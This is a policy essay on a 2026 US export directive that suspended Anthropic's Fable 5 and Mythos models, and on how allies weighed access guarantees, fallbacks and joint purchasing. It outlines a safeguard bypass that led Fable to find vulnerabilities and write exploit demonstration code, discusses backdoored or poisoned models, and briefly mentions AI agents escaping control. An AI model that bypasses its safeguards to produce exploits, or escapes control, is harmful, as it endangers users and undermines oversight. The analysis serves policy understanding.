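On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

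The government did not publish the letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security without giving details, and the company understood the concern to be a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play the problem down, but the government has not published evidence that it was more serious.

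The restrictions ended in stages:

- On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence rule for Mythos, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic restored Mythos to a set of American organisations.
- On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models.
- On 1 July Fable returned worldwide, with a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests.

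When Anthropic announced Fable's return, it promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models, quick warnings about serious ways to bypass its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued existing work. The episode led to safety commitments, but Anthropic made them to its own government, and foreign customers had no say in them.

### How allied governments reacted

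When G7 leaders met in France from 15 to 17 June, most of the criticism concerned who had lost access. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the European Commission accepted the case for measures against serious AI risks but objected to applying them to "trusted partners". According to Newsday (2026), French President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but described their response as "strictly nationalist". He promised more money for French AI in case international cooperation broke down. RTL's *L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West* (2026) reports that France's AI minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said the suspension would help Europe reduce its technological dependence.

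The leaders also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models. *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026) reports that Macron argued the scheme was in Washington's interest because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* points out that the scheme would rank America's allies, giving some broad access, others limited access and others none.

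### Loss of service and hidden tampering

The directive took away a service. Nobody accused Anthropic of tampering with Fable, and a foreign ministry that used it had no new reason to suspect a backdoor. But many Europeans called the directive a "kill switch", which makes the two problems easy to confuse. The phrase can mean a hidden function in a product, like the one American legislators imagined in a warship's radar, or a government's legal power to make a company stop serving its customers.

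The two risks need different remedies.

| Remedy | If a foreign government cuts off the service | If someone has tampered with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Access guarantee | Helps if the foreign government keeps its word | Does nothing |
| Second hosted supplier | Helps if the same government can't cut off both | Helps once officials notice the problem |
| Stored copy of an open-weight model | Keeps working | Blocks later malicious updates, but keeps any existing backdoor |
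| Domestic model trained from scratch | Keeps working if the government controls the hardware | Avoids an inherited backdoor, but leaves insiders and poisoned data |
| Right to test the model and see training records | Does nothing | Helps, within the limits of current methods |

A government that responded to the events of June by replacing Fable with a downloaded Chinese model would be safer from a cut-off but might face a greater risk of tampering. Conversely, a ministry could have excellent evidence that a hosted American model has not been tampered with and still lose access to it suddenly.

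When the service that Anthropic had withdrawn returned on 1 July, it included a new filter, which the company had added while working with the US government. Anthropic announced the change, and it made the model safer. But it also shows that a government with the power to block a hosted model can influence how the supplier changes it, so a buyer has reason to ask for notice of changes as well as continued access.

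### What the two sides would promise

The June workshop memo from Carnegie Endowment and Stanford raises the idea of trading assured access for safety and security commitments, but leaves the terms open. If Brazil signed such an agreement with the United States, Washington might publish its grounds for withdrawing a model, promise several months' notice except in an emergency, and let Brazilian hospitals and power companies keep access longer than other users. In return, Brazil might agree to test models before officials use them, report serious incidents, and stop sanctioned groups from renting access through Brazilian companies.

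These commitments mostly cover the use of AI. Many frontier safety practices, such as setting risk thresholds and testing a model during training, are the developer's job, so a country without a frontier developer can't promise them. South Korea could offer more than Brazil because it could require the teams in its national project to publish safety frameworks. The trade would therefore spread development practices mainly to countries that already build their own models, which need the guarantee less.

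The emergency exception would be hard to write. The 12 June letter cited national security, which would probably satisfy any exception that left the judgement to the US government. A stronger agreement could require the US government to show its evidence to jointly chosen testers within a few days, and to restore access if they didn't confirm the danger. Anthropic reports that the UK's AISI helped test Fable's safeguards before release, so the institute could probably have judged the Amazon report quickly. Buyers would have a practical reason to invest in skilled testers, because they would need them to enforce their access under such a clause. However, the US government might well refuse to let foreigners review a national security decision.

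### Trust, leverage and priorities

Carnegie Endowment and Stanford identify three obstacles to the trade.

One obstacle to trading model access for safety commitments is that other countries often don't see the United States as a credible long-term partner. Recent policy gives them good reason for doubt. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued rules that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips and model weights, with preferential treatment for 18 close allies. Governments in the middle tier could earn a larger allowance of chips by aligning their technology security with American policy. The Trump administration rescinded this early version of the trade in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

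The law was no more predictable. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. So in May 2026 a foreign ministry's lawyer could reasonably have concluded that export controls did not apply to the ministry's use of a hosted model. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

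*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers also suspected the government was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. The suspicion may be wrong, but if buyers can't tell a safety decision from a political one, accepting more safety commitments will not reassure them that they will keep access.

Second, countries have unequal leverage. The workshop memo suggests that the trade is most likely with countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. It is unclear what other countries could offer. Threatening to withhold even a valuable asset may work only once, because suppliers then look for alternatives. Enforcement is also unequal. The United States could cut off the models if Brazil broke its promises, but if the United States broke its own, Brazil would mainly harm itself by stopping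 testing and reporting.

The third obstacle is that catastrophic risk has low priority in debates about sovereignty. A government that sees AI agents escaping control as a remote concern will treat a commitment on this risk as a concession made for access, and may then do only the minimum required.

Existing deals suggest that a producer state is likely to ask for terms that protect its technology from rivals. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China as part of a framework for a huge AI data centre campus. These terms don't require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities, and a country with little leverage might use it all up on such terms before safety is discussed.

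### Why Europe built Galileo

Europe has faced a similar choice over satellite navigation. GPS is free to use and is run by the United States, Europe's most important military ally. But the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000, and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis afterwards. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility was enough to make Europe build its own system, Galileo, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. The combined cost was tens of billions of dollars.

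In 2007 the US government strengthened its assurances about GPS by announcing that its next generation of satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal. EU governments still agreed that year to finish Galileo, their own satellite navigation system, with public money after talks with private investors had collapsed. This suggests that even a well-written guarantee of access to AI models would not end Europe's efforts to build its own.

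But Galileo did not prevent common standards. In 2004 the EU and the United States agreed on a compatible civilian signal so that one receiver could easily use both Galileo and GPS. Europe also changed its plans for another signal that would have overlapped with an American military one. Having its own system in development gave Europe something to negotiate with. Domestic ownership did not make the service more reliable. In July 2019 a fault interrupted Galileo's navigation service for about a week, but compatibility limited the damage because receivers that could use both systems carried on with GPS.

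The comparison with Galileo is weaker on cost. A navigation satellite can work for more than a decade, while a frontier model falls behind within months, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. Europe might never catch up with American models the way it caught up with GPS. Access to AI is also easier to withdraw selectively, because a supplier can close one ministry's account, whereas GPS satellites broadcast to everyone below them. Europe therefore has even more reason to want its own frontier models than it had to want Galileo, but will find them much harder to build.

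### Guarantees with fallbacks

Woodward and Rogoyski would not rely on a guarantee alone. They propose combining negotiated access with domestic data centres for running models, stored open-weight models, computing power shared with neighbours, staff training, and basic cyber security. They also recommend that governments list the loss of a foreign model in their national risk registers and regularly practise switching to a fallback. If access were withdrawn again, officials would still have a service, though a less capable one.

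Their advice to use two suppliers, preferably from different producer states, conflicts with many purchasing rules. In practice, the producer states are the United States and China. A government that excludes Chinese developers can still use two American ones, and in June that would have been enough because OpenAI's models stayed available. But a broader order from Washington could cut off access to both.

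Access to open-weight models also depends on the two producer states. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July that Chinese officials had discussed limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu). That month, reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models led 179 technology founders and companies to write to the administration in protest. Some feared that Washington would also respond to allegations of large-scale distillation by adding Chinese open-weight developers to its main trade blacklist. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, it had not done so on those grounds and was relying on narrower measures such as purchasing bans. Either government could make the next version of a model harder to get, though neither can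 switch off a copy that a ministry has already downloaded.

The fallbacks would probably make the trade with a producer state fairer, because a buyer that can survive a cut-off can refuse terms it dislikes. But the buyer would also have less reason to accept burdensome safety commitments, so reducing its dependence may leave the producer state with less influence over how safely the buyer uses AI.

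### Buying together

Middle powers could set safety requirements themselves by adopting a joint purchasing standard. The Carnegie Endowment and Stanford discuss shared rules for buying and deploying AI as part of a "third stack" of open-source models and varied hardware, which would be an alternative to the American and Chinese ecosystems. A joint standard could also apply to American suppliers. Canada, Japan and the EU, for example, could all require a supplier to pass the same tests for hijacking, report serious incidents, give notice of changes and help customers move to another model if it withdrew its service.

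A joint standard would avoid part of the problem with priorities, because the members would choose which risks it addressed. They could also put continuity and safety terms in the same contract without waiting for the US government to offer a guarantee. The contract couldn't override a US export order, but it could require the supplier to pay for the move to another model.

The group would be difficult to keep together. Washington could offer one member early access to a powerful model if it dropped the common terms, and according to the memo, the United States is likely to prefer bilateral deals if it sees the group as a threat. The G7 talks showed how tempting such access is. The National (2026) reported that Europeans lobbied to count as a trusted partner, and Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* noted that the partners could be individual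 countries or companies. A bank or an energy company with its own access would have little reason to support its government's demands.

A joint standard would be easier to maintain if it began with requirements that suppliers could meet cheaply, such as common incident reports. Members could add more expensive tests after several large developers had accepted the first requirements.

### Which way governments have moved

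No government appears to have obtained a published, enforceable guarantee of access to foreign models since June. In July, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Washington was deciding which NATO allies could use the models most capable of hacking. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty outside the administration about its trusted-partner programme, which gives companies early access to new models. Buyers can't bargain for a place in the programme if they don't know its requirements.

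In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK's AISI until American officials had reviewed them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It had dropped the request by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cited the Telegraph. Britain has one of the most skilled testing institutes and is a close US ally, but for a few weeks neither advantage secured it early access. The quick reversal is encouraging, but the request was informal and officials could make it again.

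Purchasing offers less evidence, since no public contract or tender seems to cite the June withdrawal as the reason for choosing a domestic model. Macron promised funding in response to the withdrawal, but the European Commission had announced its plans for European AI and cloud services earlier in June, before the directive, so the withdrawal did not prompt those plans.

The Paris Call is some sign of movement towards shared rules, but the United States did not sign it, and nothing published shows that its signatories acted because of what happened in June.

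Comparing the terms of national AI programmes and purchases before and after 12 June would provide better evidence. If governments had moved towards shared rules, more of the later contracts would require tests that other countries recognise, and more of the funding for national developers would depend on published safety frameworks. If they had moved away, the later programmes would contain stricter rules on origin and no new safety conditions, and governments would share fewer test results with allies. Spending on domestic models would not by itself show which way governments had moved, since Europe built Galileo and agreed on common signals at the same time.

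An agreement between governments that offered access to models in return for limits on Chinese technology would show that access can be traded for geopolitical concessions. To show that access can be traded for safety commitments, an agreement would have to make access depend on testing or incident reporting, and the buyer would have to continue the testing or reporting after receiving the models.
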